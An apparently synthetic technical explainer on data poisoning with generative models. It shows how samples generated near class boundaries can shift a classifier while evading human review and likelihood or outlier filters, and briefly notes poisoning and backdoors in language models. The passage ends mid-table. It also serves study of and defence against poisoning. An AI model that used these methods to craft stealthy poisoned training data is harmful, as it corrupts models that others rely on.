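# Poisoned training samples near class boundaries, made with generative models

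## Background: data poisoning, class boundaries and generative models

Data poisoning means putting harmful examples into the data from which a machine-learning model learns, so that the model makes mistakes that suit an attacker. The examples need not look harmful. In *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019) trained a generative model, a program that produces new images resembling those it learned from, on small grey pictures of footwear. They labelled its output "ankle boot" and put it in a training set in place of genuine boots. The researchers thought many of the generated pictures could pass equally well for high-top sneakers, though they didn't test this with outside viewers. They also noticed that some genuine pictures in the collection are just as hard to place, so anyone checking the set by eye would have little reason to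 remove the generated ones.

Poisoning attacks happen while a model is being trained, whereas evasion attacks alter the inputs to a trained model. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, researchers trained a spam filter on spam containing many words from ordinary mail, which made it block more ordinary mail. Many systems still learn from whatever data users and websites supply. PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, let users confirm or correct its verdicts, and Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that a hostile user could submit false corrections.

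*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes how attacks have since expanded from lowering accuracy to planting hidden triggers, and now also target large language models and models that many parties train jointly. In their survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) list published attacks on each stage of language model training, from scraped web text to the human preference data that shapes a model's behavior. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) adds that the effects of even a tiny share of poisoned data can survive later safety training.

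### How a classifier learns and where its boundary lies

A classifier is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. In supervised learning it learns from pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input, say the 784 brightness values of a 28-by-28-pixel image, and $y$ is its label. For each $x$, a classifier with parameters $w$ computes a probability $p_w(k \mid x)$ for every class $k$, and these probabilities add up to one. The usual loss on a single pair is

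$$-\log p_w(y \mid x),$$

which is close to zero when the labelled class gets a probability near one, and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent: find the direction in which the loss falls fastest, move the parameters a small step that way, repeat. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a label is right.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. With two classes, it lies where both have a probability of one half. In a classifier for the ten digits, the boundary between 3 and 5 lies where those two tie for the highest probability. Away from the boundary, one class is clearly more probable than the rest, so the probabilities roughly measure how ambiguous the classifier's output is for any input.

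A toy problem from Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, is simple enough to work out by hand. Points in a plane come from two round Gaussian clouds, a positive one centred at $(1.5, 0)$ and a negative one at $(-1.5, 0)$, each with variance 0.6 in every direction. If both classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true probability that a point is positive:

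$$P(+ \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5x_1}},$$

where $x_1$ is the horizontal coordinate. At the centre of the positive cloud this comes to 99.9%. At $x_1 = 0.2$ it is 73%, and on the vertical line $x_1 = 0$ it is exactly 50%, so that nobody, however well informed, could do better there than toss a coin. A classifier has no access to this formula. Paudice and colleagues gave theirs 25 points from each cloud, and it drew the best straight line it could from those fifty. Adding one well-chosen poisoned point then shifted the line considerably.

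### Three senses of "ambiguous"

An ambiguous sample is an input that fits two classes about equally well, but what this means depends on whether the standard is a classifier, human judgment, or the true data distribution. For a classifier, it means that $p_w(a \mid x)$ and $p_w(b \mid x)$ are about equal. For people, it means that viewers disagree or cannot decide. Under the true data distribution, it means that about half of all such inputs belong to each class.

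In the toy problem, the poisoned point moved the classifier's boundary, but the true boundary stayed at $x_1 = 0$. A point on the new boundary is ambiguous for the poisoned classifier but may clearly belong to one class under the true distribution.

The gap between classifiers and people can be even wider. Images taken from a neural network's boundary are often just noisy, according to *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), a study of facial expressions. In a companion study of handwritten digits, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), researchers steered an image generator towards a network's boundary between, for example, 3 and 5. To keep the results legible, they first asked people whether such images were digits at all, trained a second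 model on the answers, and used it as a further guide for the generator. They then asked 246 participants to identify the digits in 19,952 images. The extra step was needed because a tie in the network's output does not necessarily make an image look like two digits at once. People also differ from one another. The researchers on facial expressions proposed that each person draws the line between two emotions in a somewhat different place, and they built their study of 66 participants around that idea.

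People's judgments can also differ from the true distribution. Suppose a shop photographs its shoes from an angle that hides the ankle. Viewers may split evenly over whether one picture shows a boot, but if every shoe with that sole in the shop's catalogue is a boot, the true probability of "boot" is close to one.

An image's class can be ambiguous to people, to the classifier, or under the true distribution, and each matters differently for poisoning. Reviewers are less likely to object to a label when the image looks ambiguous to them, while the classifier's probabilities affect how the sample changes training. The true distribution determines whether the label is wrong. If an image is equally likely to be a boot or another class, "boot" is a reasonable label for it, but an attacker who adds many such images and labels them all "boot" misrepresents the true distribution.

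### What an attacker wants, knows and controls

An availability attack lowers overall accuracy until the model is of little use. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues formulated this as choosing poisoned points that maximise the trained classifier's loss on clean, held-out examples. An error-specific attack aims to cause one kind of mistake, such as reading an 8 as a 3. For this, they relabelled clean 8s as "3" and chose poisoned points that minimise the loss on these relabelled digits. Against a linear classifier trained on 1,000 digits, up to 40 poisoned points raised the error on 8s from about 20% to about 50%, mostly because the classifier read them as 3s. The error on genuine 3s rose slightly.

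A targeted attack changes the model's prediction on one chosen input and leaves its other behaviour unchanged. This is easy if the attacker can set labels, because the model can learn the wanted label from a few inserted samples that carry it. NIST notes that most research on targeted attacks therefore assumes the attacker cannot set labels. A backdoor attack makes the model give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a trigger pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The attacker needs some control over both the training data and the later inputs, which must contain the trigger.

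Terminology varies. NIST has no separate class for error-specific attacks. The researchers behind the boot pictures call an attack that makes a classifier read 3s as 5s "targeted", although it applies to a whole class of digits.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and the model's design. This is rarely realistic, but it shows the worst that could happen. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing except, at most, the model's answers to queries, and gray-box attackers fall in between. An attacker without access to the real classifier can train a substitute, called a surrogate classifier, and design the poison against that.

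How well poison designed against a surrogate model works on the target depends on the types of both models. In the 2017 experiments on spam and malware, poison designed against one linear classifier did about as much damage to another linear classifier, but less to a small neural network. On digits, poison designed against a linear classifier had no effect on a convolutional network, a deep network built for images.

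Attackers also differ in how much of the data they control. The strongest control both the inputs (the features) and their labels, while others control only the inputs. For example, a malware author can submit files to a shared collection, but antivirus software labels them. In semi-supervised learning, which uses a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled one, an attacker may change predictions by poisoning only the unlabelled set, because the training procedure spreads labels to it.

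The term "clean-label" has two slightly different meanings. NIST uses it for attacks in which the adversary does not control the label. It is also commonly used more loosely for samples whose labels look right to a person. The boot pictures meet the looser definition at best, because Muñoz-González and colleagues assumed an attacker who assigns the labels, though those labels are hard to dispute. Whether an attack on a real system could use such pictures depends on who labels them. An independent annotator who sees a high-top sneaker may label it "sneaker", in which case the poisoning fails.

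### Generative models

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses an input $x$ into a short vector $z$ called a latent code, and a decoder network, which turns the code back into an approximation of $x$. Training minimises the difference between the original and the reconstruction, so the code has to keep what matters most for redrawing the image. The space of all codes is called the latent space. In a plain autoencoder, large parts of this space may not decode to sensible images. A variational autoencoder reduces this problem by encoding each input as a small cloud of codes and pulling all the clouds towards one common bell-shaped distribution. Decoding a code drawn at random from this distribution produces a new image. These images tend to be blurry, and the study of digits on a network's boundary found them too alike for its purpose.

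A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. A generator $G$ turns a random code $z$ into an image, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. If $\tilde x = G(z)$ is a generated image and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many images, the two train against each other on the objective

$$\min_G \max_D \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(\tilde x)\big)\big] \Big).$$

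The first term rewards the discriminator for giving real images a high probability, and the second rewards it for giving generated images a low one. Training adjusts the generator's parameters to lower the second term. If training fully succeeds, generated images follow the same distribution as real ones, and the discriminator can do no better than 50% accuracy. In practice, GANs are hard to train and sometimes collapse into producing the same few images.

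Diffusion models learn to remove noise. During training one takes a real image $x_0$, mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ to obtain

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon,$$

and trains a network to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$ and the step number $t$. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly one to nearly zero, so the last steps are almost pure noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. Many systems do this in the latent space of an autoencoder, which is cheaper than working on pixels. Since generation takes many small steps, an outside signal can nudge each of them, which is how researchers can push digits towards a classifier's boundary.

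Any of these models can also take a class label as input, which makes it a conditional generative model. It then learns the distribution of images given a class, so a user can request an image of a boot. In a conditional GAN, the discriminator also receives the label. It compares a generated "boot" only with real boots, so training penalises a realistic image of another kind of shoe. This is useful to an attacker because it ties a sample's appearance to the label it will carry. Other attributes, including a text description, can replace the class label.

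### From bi-level optimisation to generators

The boot pictures came out of dissatisfaction with an earlier approach, which treats poisoning as one optimisation problem nested inside another. Write $D_{tr}$ for the clean training set, $D_{val}$ for clean examples held back for checking, and $D_p$ for the poison. The attacker solves

$$\max_{D_p} \; L(D_{val}, \hat w) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat w = \arg\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w).$$

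Choosing the poison is a bi-level optimisation problem. The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training on the mixed data, with loss $\mathcal{L}$. The outer problem is to adjust the poison so that the trained classifier does as badly as possible on clean data, as measured by $L$. Solving this by gradient steps requires knowing how the trained parameters $\hat w$ would change if a poisoned point moved slightly.

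For simple classifiers, a formula gives the change in the trained parameters when a poisoned sample changes, but it requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and memory grows with the square. The modest digit-reading network that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked in 2017 had more than 450,000 parameters, so its matrix would have over 200 billion entries. The attacker must also retrain the classifier repeatedly as the poison changes, a computational burden that *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first decade, singles out.

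Their remedy, back-gradient optimisation, stops the inner training after a fixed number of steps and then traces those steps backwards to recover the gradient. This made it feasible to attack a whole deep network, but the attack did little damage. Ten poisoned points among 1,000 training images barely changed the network's error, whereas the same number raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. They suggest that deep networks may resist very small amounts of poison, and one small experiment on three digits can hardly support a stronger conclusion.

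The other problem was that the poison stood out. In the toy problem of the two clouds, Paudice and colleagues let the optimisation move its single point anywhere within a square, and it ended up at the edge, far from the genuine data. This is expected for a linear classifier, since a point's loss keeps growing the further it lies on the wrong side of the boundary. On a real task, telling handwritten 7s from 1s, 20% poison raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%. A filter that discarded points far from a trusted set of 800 images reduced the error to about 7%.

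In the spam experiment by Paudice and colleagues, optimised poison did more harm than randomly flipped labels when the data was not filtered. At 20% poison, the optimised attack raised the error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and random flips raised it to 18.0%. With the filter in place, random flips did more harm, leaving an error of 14.9% compared with about 12% for the optimised attack. Emails with flipped labels are harder to filter out because they are still real emails and lie among the others. Paudice and colleagues concluded that an attack trades damage against detectability, and that researchers should account for detectability when designing attacks. The bi-level scheme can do this by requiring every poisoned point to pass the filter, but this adds to an already heavy computation.

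In *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017) trained an autoencoder to generate poisoned samples, using the victim network's loss on clean data as the training signal. The autoencoder produced samples up to 239 times faster than their direct gradient method, but each attack did slightly less damage. The method had no mechanism for keeping the samples inconspicuous, and they proposed detecting such samples by their unusually high loss. Two years later, researchers used the discriminator of a GAN to make poisoned samples more realistic.

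Zhao and colleagues divide poisoning algorithms into six families: hand-made rules, label flipping, manipulation of a network's internal features, bi-level optimisation, methods that estimate the influence of individual training examples, and generative attacks. Their summary lists only five generative works, from 2017 to 2024. Four of the five concern images, and all of them use autoencoders or GANs.

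## Smoothness: why a generative model can produce samples between classes

Autoencoders and GANs both compute an image as a continuous function of its latent code, so a small change in the code makes a small change in the image. If one code decodes to a boot and another to a sneaker, moving steadily from the first code to the second gradually changes the image from a boot to a sneaker. An attacker who wants an image between the two classes can look near the point where the class changes.

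Finding a usable image on the path between two classes depends on three assumptions. The generator must be smooth, so that the images change without jumps. Codes between the classes must decode to realistic images rather than smears. The class must also change gradually and directly, for example from boot to sneaker without passing through "handbag". Smoothness holds mathematically for nearly every neural network, but the other two assumptions can only be tested by experiment, and the results differ a lot between datasets.

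### What smoothness guarantees

The Lipschitz constant of a generator $G$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|G(z) - G(z')\| \le L\,\|z - z'\|$$

holds for every pair of codes $z$ and $z'$. The bars stand for straight-line distance, taken over all pixels on the left and over all coordinates of the code on the right. With $L = 10$, moving the code by 0.1 moves the image by at most 1. Neural networks have such a constant because they alternate matrix multiplications with simple activation functions. Each step stretches distances by a limited factor, and so does the whole chain. Designers often push the constant down on purpose. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, give the example of BigGAN and SAGAN, two large image generators that limit how far each layer can stretch its input, which makes training more stable.

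Continuity is enough to produce a tie in a classifier. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that a two-class classifier gives to "boot" for the image a fraction $t$ of the way along the path. Since $p(t)$ starts above one half, ends below it, and changes continuously, it equals one half at some point. With ten classes, a third class, such as handbag, may be the most probable in the middle. The path then crosses from boot to handbag and from handbag to sneaker without touching the boundary between boots and sneakers.

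This argument also applies without a generator. Fading one photograph pixel by pixel into another of a different class also crosses a boundary, but the halfway image looks like a double exposure. A generator helps an attacker only to the extent that its in-between images look better than that, and continuity doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Why some output must fall between classes

Most users draw the code at random from a Gaussian distribution instead of steering it, and even then some of the output lands outside the genuine classes. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues, 2020) proved this for a generator that covers two equally likely classes with an empty gap between them. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the two sets of genuine images, $D$ the distance between them, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ the sets of codes that the generator maps into $M_1$ and $M_2$ respectively.

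Smoothness keeps the two sets of codes apart. Images from different classes differ by at least $D$, and the generator stretches distances by a factor of at most $L$, so their codes differ by at least $D/L$. If we enlarge each set by adding every code closer to it than half that distance, $\varepsilon = D/2L$, the enlarged sets still don't overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most one.

How much probability does the thickening add? The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the minimum. Among all sets with the same Gaussian probability, a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut, gains the least when it is thickened. Let $\Phi$ be the normal distribution function, so that $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. A half-space with probability $q$ has its cut at $\Phi^{-1}(q)$, and thickening shifts the cut by $\varepsilon$. If a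 share $\alpha$ of the generator's output belongs to the genuine classes, half to each, then

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha/2) + \varepsilon\right) \le 1.$$

So $\Phi$ is at most one half here, which means that the expression inside it is at most zero. This gives $\alpha \le 2\Phi(-\varepsilon)$. Since $\Phi(-\varepsilon) = 1 - \Phi(\varepsilon)$, the share of the output that belongs to neither class is

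$$1 - \alpha \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2L}\right) - 1.$$

With $D = 1$, that is about 38% of everything the generator produces when $L = 1$, about 4% when $L = 10$, and about 0.4% when $L = 100$. The version here follows from a line in Tanielian and colleagues' proof and is a little stronger than the theorem they state. This version can't be improved in general. If each class consists of a single image, a generator can split the space of codes with a flat cut and pass from one image to the other at its maximum rate $L$, and then exactly this share of its samples falls between the two.

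A generator can avoid producing samples in the gap by dropping one of the classes, a failure known as mode collapse. Salmona and colleagues showed that either way, the generated distribution stays at least a certain distance from the real one for any value of $L$, and that this minimum distance is largest when both classes are equally common. The problem gets worse with more classes. In a toy experiment by Tanielian and colleagues with 25 clusters of points spaced 27 units apart, hardly any generated points landed on a cluster.

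Later work has found related limits in other settings. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) derives one for controllers that learn by imitating demonstrations. The number of distinct actions a generator can cover grows with its Lipschitz constant and shrinks as the actions move apart. *Morphological Flow Matching* (2026) proves, without using a Lipschitz constant, that no continuous map can turn Gaussian noise into data that lies on two separate sets. Diffusion models largely avoid these limits in practice because they apply a network many times, and the combined map can be far steeper than the network itself.

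### What the in-between images look like

The proof shows that some outputs fall outside both classes, but not what they look like. To find these outputs, Tanielian and colleagues measured how fast the image changes around each code. A generator that covers two separate classes can keep stray images rare only if its output changes quickly between the classes, so the codes where the image changes fastest are likely to produce the images in between. On handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, the outputs from these codes included digits resembling both a 0 and a 6. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes and shoes, they included shoes with unrealistic shapes. An attacker would want the ambiguous digits but not the misshapen shoes. The researchers described the images themselves and did not test how outside viewers saw them.

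In their experiments, steepness was only a rough guide to whether a generated image lay away from the real data. They counted an image as good if its features in a trained classifier were close to those of real images. By this standard, 91.2% of the digits and 86.3% of the clothing images were good. Discarding the steepest fifth raised these figures to 93.3% and 89.8%, so only about one in six of the discarded digits and just over one in four of the discarded clothing images failed the test.

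Salmona and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder and a GAN on numbers drawn from two bell curves centred at $-10$ and $10$. The autoencoder produced many values in the middle, while the GAN produced few but missed parts of the two curves. Each model produced about as few middle values as its measured Lipschitz constant allowed, and the GAN's constant was much larger. When they capped the GAN's constant at 1, it produced values mostly from one curve. On real images of 3s and 7s, the pattern was the same but weaker, probably because those two digits are less cleanly separated.

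How steep would a perfect generator have to be? For two equally common Gaussian clouds with standard deviation $\sigma$ and centres a distance $d$ apart, Salmona and colleagues proved that reproducing them exactly takes

$$L \ge \sigma\, e^{d^2/8\sigma^2}.$$

For the two clouds of the toy problem, which lie 3 apart with a variance of 0.6, this comes to about 5, which a network can easily reach. For the bell curves at $-10$ and $10$, with a standard deviation of 1, it is $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, which no network comes near.

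The clouds in the toy problem overlap, and many real classes do too. Salmona and colleagues consider it an open question whether natural images form separate groups at all. Tanielian and colleagues think that digits probably do, since people designed them to be easy to tell apart. In *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2022) tried to check whether images form separate groups by sorting them by their features. A linear classifier could tell the resulting groups apart with an accuracy of 98.1% on MNIST and 93.9% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. But a linear classifier can also separate groups that touch, so this is weak evidence of an empty gap between them.

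For poisoning, whether the classes overlap or have a gap between them matters more than the size of the bound, and an attacker is better off with overlap. If there is an empty gap, the generator produces in-between images because of its own limits, and since no real image looks like them, they may well be malformed. If the classes overlap, as ankle boots and high-top sneakers seem to, $D$ and the bound are both zero. The generator still produces in-between images, because it learned them from real images that are hard to classify, and training pushed it to make them realistic.

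### Whether the class changes gradually

A direct route from one class to another requires an orderly latent space, in which each class occupies one region and neighbouring regions meet along a simple border. Issenhuth and colleagues studied a GAN trained on three kinds of digit, with three-dimensional latent codes. The codes whose images a classifier labelled with low confidence lay in three narrow strips, each where two regions met, that together formed a propeller shape. This shape is close to the one that mathematicians have proved divides a Gaussian into three equal parts with the least border.

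They then tested whether regions bulge or bend on harder data. They took pairs of codes from the same class, moved along the straight line between them, and used a classifier to check whether the class stayed the same. It did in 98.7% of cases on MNIST, in 75% or 84% on CIFAR-10, depending on the generator, and in about 40% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Part of the drop comes from the classifier, which was right on only 61.8% of real CIFAR-100 images. Even so, if a path between two images of the same class often passes through other classes, a path from one class to another is unlikely to cross only one border.

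The latent space for faces is more orderly, at least for a single attribute. In *LatentPoison* (2017), Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta trained a variational autoencoder on photographs of faces and learned one fixed shift of the latent code that turned a serious face into a smiling one. The opposite shift removed the smile. A separate classifier's average confidence was 0.98 for the added smiles and 0.95 for the removed ones. The researchers attribute this to the nearly linear structure of the latent space. They wanted to tamper with codes on the way to the decoder, so they sought a confident switch between the two expressions and didn't need the half-smiles in between.

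In *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning*, Upadhyay and Mukherjee (2020) tried to generate images between classes. They added a random vector, based on the typical codes of a class, to an image's code, and trained the system to raise the probability of a classifier's second choice until it at least matched that of the first. Despite the word "poisoning" in the title, this is an evasion attack. It succeeded on about half of the MNIST digits and about 80% of a set of photographed house numbers.

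When two classes lie far apart, realism and gradual change conflict. A small $L$ spreads the crossing over a wide band of codes, so many codes produce in-between images that are far from any real data. A large $L$ lets the band shrink to a width of $D/L$. With $D = 1$ and $L = 100$, that is 0.01, and the class flips almost at once. An attacker can still find the band, since every continuous path between the classes crosses it. So the bound measures how often random sampling produces in-between images, and a low rate does little to protect a classifier from someone who searches for them. How gradually the classifier's output changes also depends on the classifier's smoothness.

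### What changes when the generator takes a label

A conditional generator computes $G(z, y)$ from a code $z$ and a label $y$, so each label has its own map from Gaussian noise to images of that class. The proof of the gap bound does not apply here, because it relies on two classes sharing one Gaussian. In the example with $L = 10$, the share of output that must fall between the classes drops from 4% to zero.

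Gaps can remain between groups of images within a single class. ImageNet's "bubble" class shows bubbles in many different surroundings, and Tanielian and colleagues found that a BigGAN conditioned on this class still produced malformed images, again mostly at the latent codes where its output changes fastest. These images lie between two kinds of bubble image and need not be near any other class, so they are of little use for blurring a boundary between classes.

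One way to get between classes again is to blend the labels. The network receives a label as a vector, say $(1, 0)$ for a boot and $(0, 1)$ for a sneaker, or as two longer vectors $e_a$ and $e_b$ that it learned during training. The input

$$G\big(z,\; (1-t)\,e_a + t\,e_b\big)$$

is a valid calculation for every $t$ between 0 and 1. As $t$ grows, the image moves continuously from a boot to a sneaker. But training used only $t = 0$ and $t = 1$. The discriminator never judged an image made with $t = 0.5$, and nothing in the loss penalised a bad one. Smoothness keeps images near either end similar to proper boots or proper sneakers. Halfway, the result depends on how the network happens to behave on a label it never saw.

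The attacker can also leave the label at "boot" and vary only the noise. If some genuine boots look like high-tops, then some noise codes produce such boots, and training did cover them. But the conditional generator produces such boots only about as often as they occur in the data, so the attacker needs a way to pick them out.

### Why straight midpoints fail

Blending two latent codes raises a similar problem of inputs that never occurred in training. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, explained it with a code of 100 coordinates, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The squares of the coordinates average 1, so the squared length is about 100 and the length about 10. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7, so almost all codes lie in a thin shell about 10 from the origin.

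The average of two independent codes has variance $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$ in each coordinate, so its length is about $\sqrt{50}$, or roughly 7, which is more than four standard deviations below the typical length. The generator will almost never have received such a short code during training, and White's examples from a GAN show weak, poorly formed images in the middle of straight paths. This problem would not arise in two dimensions, where lengths vary so much that a midpoint's length is not unusual.

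Spherical interpolation replaces the straight line with an arc. If $\theta$ is the angle between $z_1$ and $z_2$, the point a fraction $t$ of the way is

$$\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, z_1 + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, z_2.$$

Two random codes in 100 dimensions are almost at right angles, so at $t = \tfrac12$ spherical interpolation weights each by about 0.71, instead of the 0.5 used on a straight line. This brings the length back to 10. If the two codes are equally long, the midpoints of the arc and the line point in the same direction and differ only in length. Spherical interpolation therefore restores the image quality but doesn't place the sample on the boundary, because the class may change well before or after the halfway point.

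In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) measured the difference on Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator. They took 1,250 pairs of photographs, each pair from a single class, recovered a code for each photograph, and generated images from codes between the two in each pair.

| Method | In-between images recognised as the pair's class | Distance from real images (FID) |
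|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.9% | 199 |
| Spherical interpolation | 64.6% | 42.6 |
| Bodin and colleagues' method | 67.4% | 38.9 |

FID compares statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The proposed method divides a weighted sum of codes by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which restores the right distribution for any number of codes. In this test, midpoints on a straight line between two codes did badly, and midpoints on an arc did much better. All the pairs stayed within one class, so the test can't show how realistic an image halfway between two classes would be.

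A latent code must have the right length, but that is not enough. Bodin and colleagues found that a code whose coordinates are all equal can have exactly the right length and still fail to produce an image, because nothing like it occurs in random noise. White also warned of "dead zones", parts of the latent space that the training examples never filled. Landolsi and Kahl (2025), in *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, found that codes recovered from real photographs share a small common bias. Averaging $N$ of them cancels most of the noise but leaves the bias, and restoring the length then multiplies the bias by about $\sqrt{N}$. That factor is 8 for 64 images, which can ruin the result, but only 1.4 for two, so the bias is a minor problem for an attacker who blends one image from each class.

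### Images blended between classes, and what likelihood reveals

Some generative models can calculate an image's likelihood, a number for how probable the image is under the model. If images that fall between classes had low likelihoods, this number could be used to check realism automatically. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, using conditional models that compute an image's likelihood under each class and pick a class by Bayes' rule. Their model was a version of Glow, a flow model, which turns images into codes through a chain of invertible steps.

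They took two real images $x_0$ and $x_1$ from different classes, both correctly classified and both above a likelihood threshold for real images, and blended the pixels:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha\, x_1 + (1 - \alpha)\, x_0.$$

On MNIST, with 1,487 pairs, the model behaved as one would hope. The likelihood fell between the two ends of each path, and the class probabilities changed sharply. Only 0.5% of paths stayed above the threshold at all 100 points checked.

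On CIFAR-10, with 1,179 pairs, the model's blends changed smoothly from one class to the other and scored slightly higher on average than the real photographs at the ends. All the blends cleared a threshold that only 78.6% of real test photographs clear. This comparison is a little unfair because the researchers chose end images that had already cleared the threshold, but that doesn't explain why the blends scored higher than those images. An evasion attack that moves along the region between two classes gave matching results. When adjusted to avoid detection by likelihood, it succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 and never on MNIST.

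Fetaya and colleagues attributed the difference to how much of an image its class determines. If a picture is known to show a 7, most of its pixels are easy to guess. If a photograph is known to show a cat, the cat's position, its pose and the background are still unknown. To test this, they replaced the black background of the MNIST digits with grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still recognised 98% of the digits, but blends between them now scored like the CIFAR-10 blends. Averaging probably also improves the blends' scores directly. It lowers the contrast of two unrelated photographs, just as it shortens Gaussian codes, and a picture with less contrast is easier to predict. On MNIST, averaging creates half-grey strokes that the training set lacks.

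The label hardly affects the likelihood, which can be expressed as the number of bits needed to store the image, with fewer bits for more probable images. Their model needed about 3.5 bits for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, or nearly 11,000 bits in total. Knowing which of ten classes the photograph belongs to saves at most $\log_2 10$, about 3.3 bits. Even when a model is 99.999% sure of the right class, the right and wrong labels differ by only about 20 bits, and the likelihood varies far more than that from one photograph to the next. An image with the wrong label therefore doesn't stand out, and neither does an ambiguous image with a debatable one.

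The experiment tested pixel blends, so it is not evidence that blending latent codes gives realistic pictures. It also covered small images and older models, although PixelCNN++, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, behaved similarly. It does show that a high likelihood doesn't prove an image looks real. A filter using the CIFAR-10 threshold would have discarded about a fifth of the genuine photographs and kept every pixel blend.

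## What a sample near the boundary does to the classifier

The label on an in-between training image largely determines how the image affects the classifier. A picture halfway between a boot and a sneaker shifts the classifier's boundary if it is labeled "boot", but may not shift it if the label gives each class a probability of one half.

### Why hard examples pull more than easy ones

A classifier computes a score $f_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

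$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

Each training step changes the parameters in proportion to the slope of the loss $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the labelled class. The slope of the loss with respect to $p_y$ is $-1/p_y$, and the slope of $p_y$ with respect to its own score is $p_y(1-p_y)$. Their product is $p_y - 1$, a derivation that *Well-classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) sets out in full. For every other class the result is simply $p_k$. If $q_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest, the whole gradient is

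$$\nabla_w(-\log p_y) = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,\nabla_w f_k .$$

With two classes, an example's effect on the parameter update is weighted by $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the example's label. The weight is 0.01 for an easy example whose label gets 99%, 0.5 for an example on the boundary, and 0.99 for a mislabelled example whose label gets only 1%. By this measure, a boundary sample has fifty times the weight of the easy one and about half the weight of the mislabelled one.

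The fading of easy examples is a problem in other work, such as tracing a language model's output back to its training documents, because words that the model predicts confidently leave almost no gradient. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) proposes a different loss for this reason.

The length of the vector $p - q$, averaged over several training runs, also serves as a score for how much an example matters. *BERT on a Data Diet* (2022) derives it as an estimate of the gradient's size, assuming that the terms $\nabla_w f_k$ are equally large and at right angles to each other. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), the CIFAR-10 photographs with the lowest scores were plain views of typical objects. When the researchers used several versions of the score to discard the lowest-scoring half of the training set, only versions that took the label into account did clearly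 better than discarding images at random. An example's pull therefore depends on both the image and its label.

A sample's effect on the training update depends on $\nabla_w f_k$ as well as the weight $1-p_y$. In a linear classifier, this gradient is the input itself, so for the same $1-p_y$, a point farther from the origin has a larger effect.

An attacker who just asks a generator for boots will mostly get weak poisoning samples. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports that ordinary generated images tended to be simplified, typical members of their class that were easier to separate by class than real images.

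### A worked example with two bell curves

The damage from poisoning can be calculated exactly for a simple classifier on one-dimensional data. The two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with variance 1. The "−" class has mean −1 and the "+" class has mean +1. The classifier estimates the mean of each class and splits at the midpoint. With plenty of clean data, the split lies at 0, which minimizes the error, and the error is $\Phi(-1) = 15.87\%$ in each class.

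Suppose an attacker replaces 5% of the "+" examples, which is 2.5% of the whole set, with points at 0, also labeled "+". Both classes are equally probable at 0 under the true distribution, so none of these labels can be called wrong individually. The estimated "+" mean drops to $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.95$, and the split moves to $(0.95 - 1)/2 = -0.025$. If the attacker puts the same points at −3 instead, the estimated mean drops to 0.80 and the split moves to −0.1.

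| | Clean data | 5% of "+" at 0 | 5% of "+" at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
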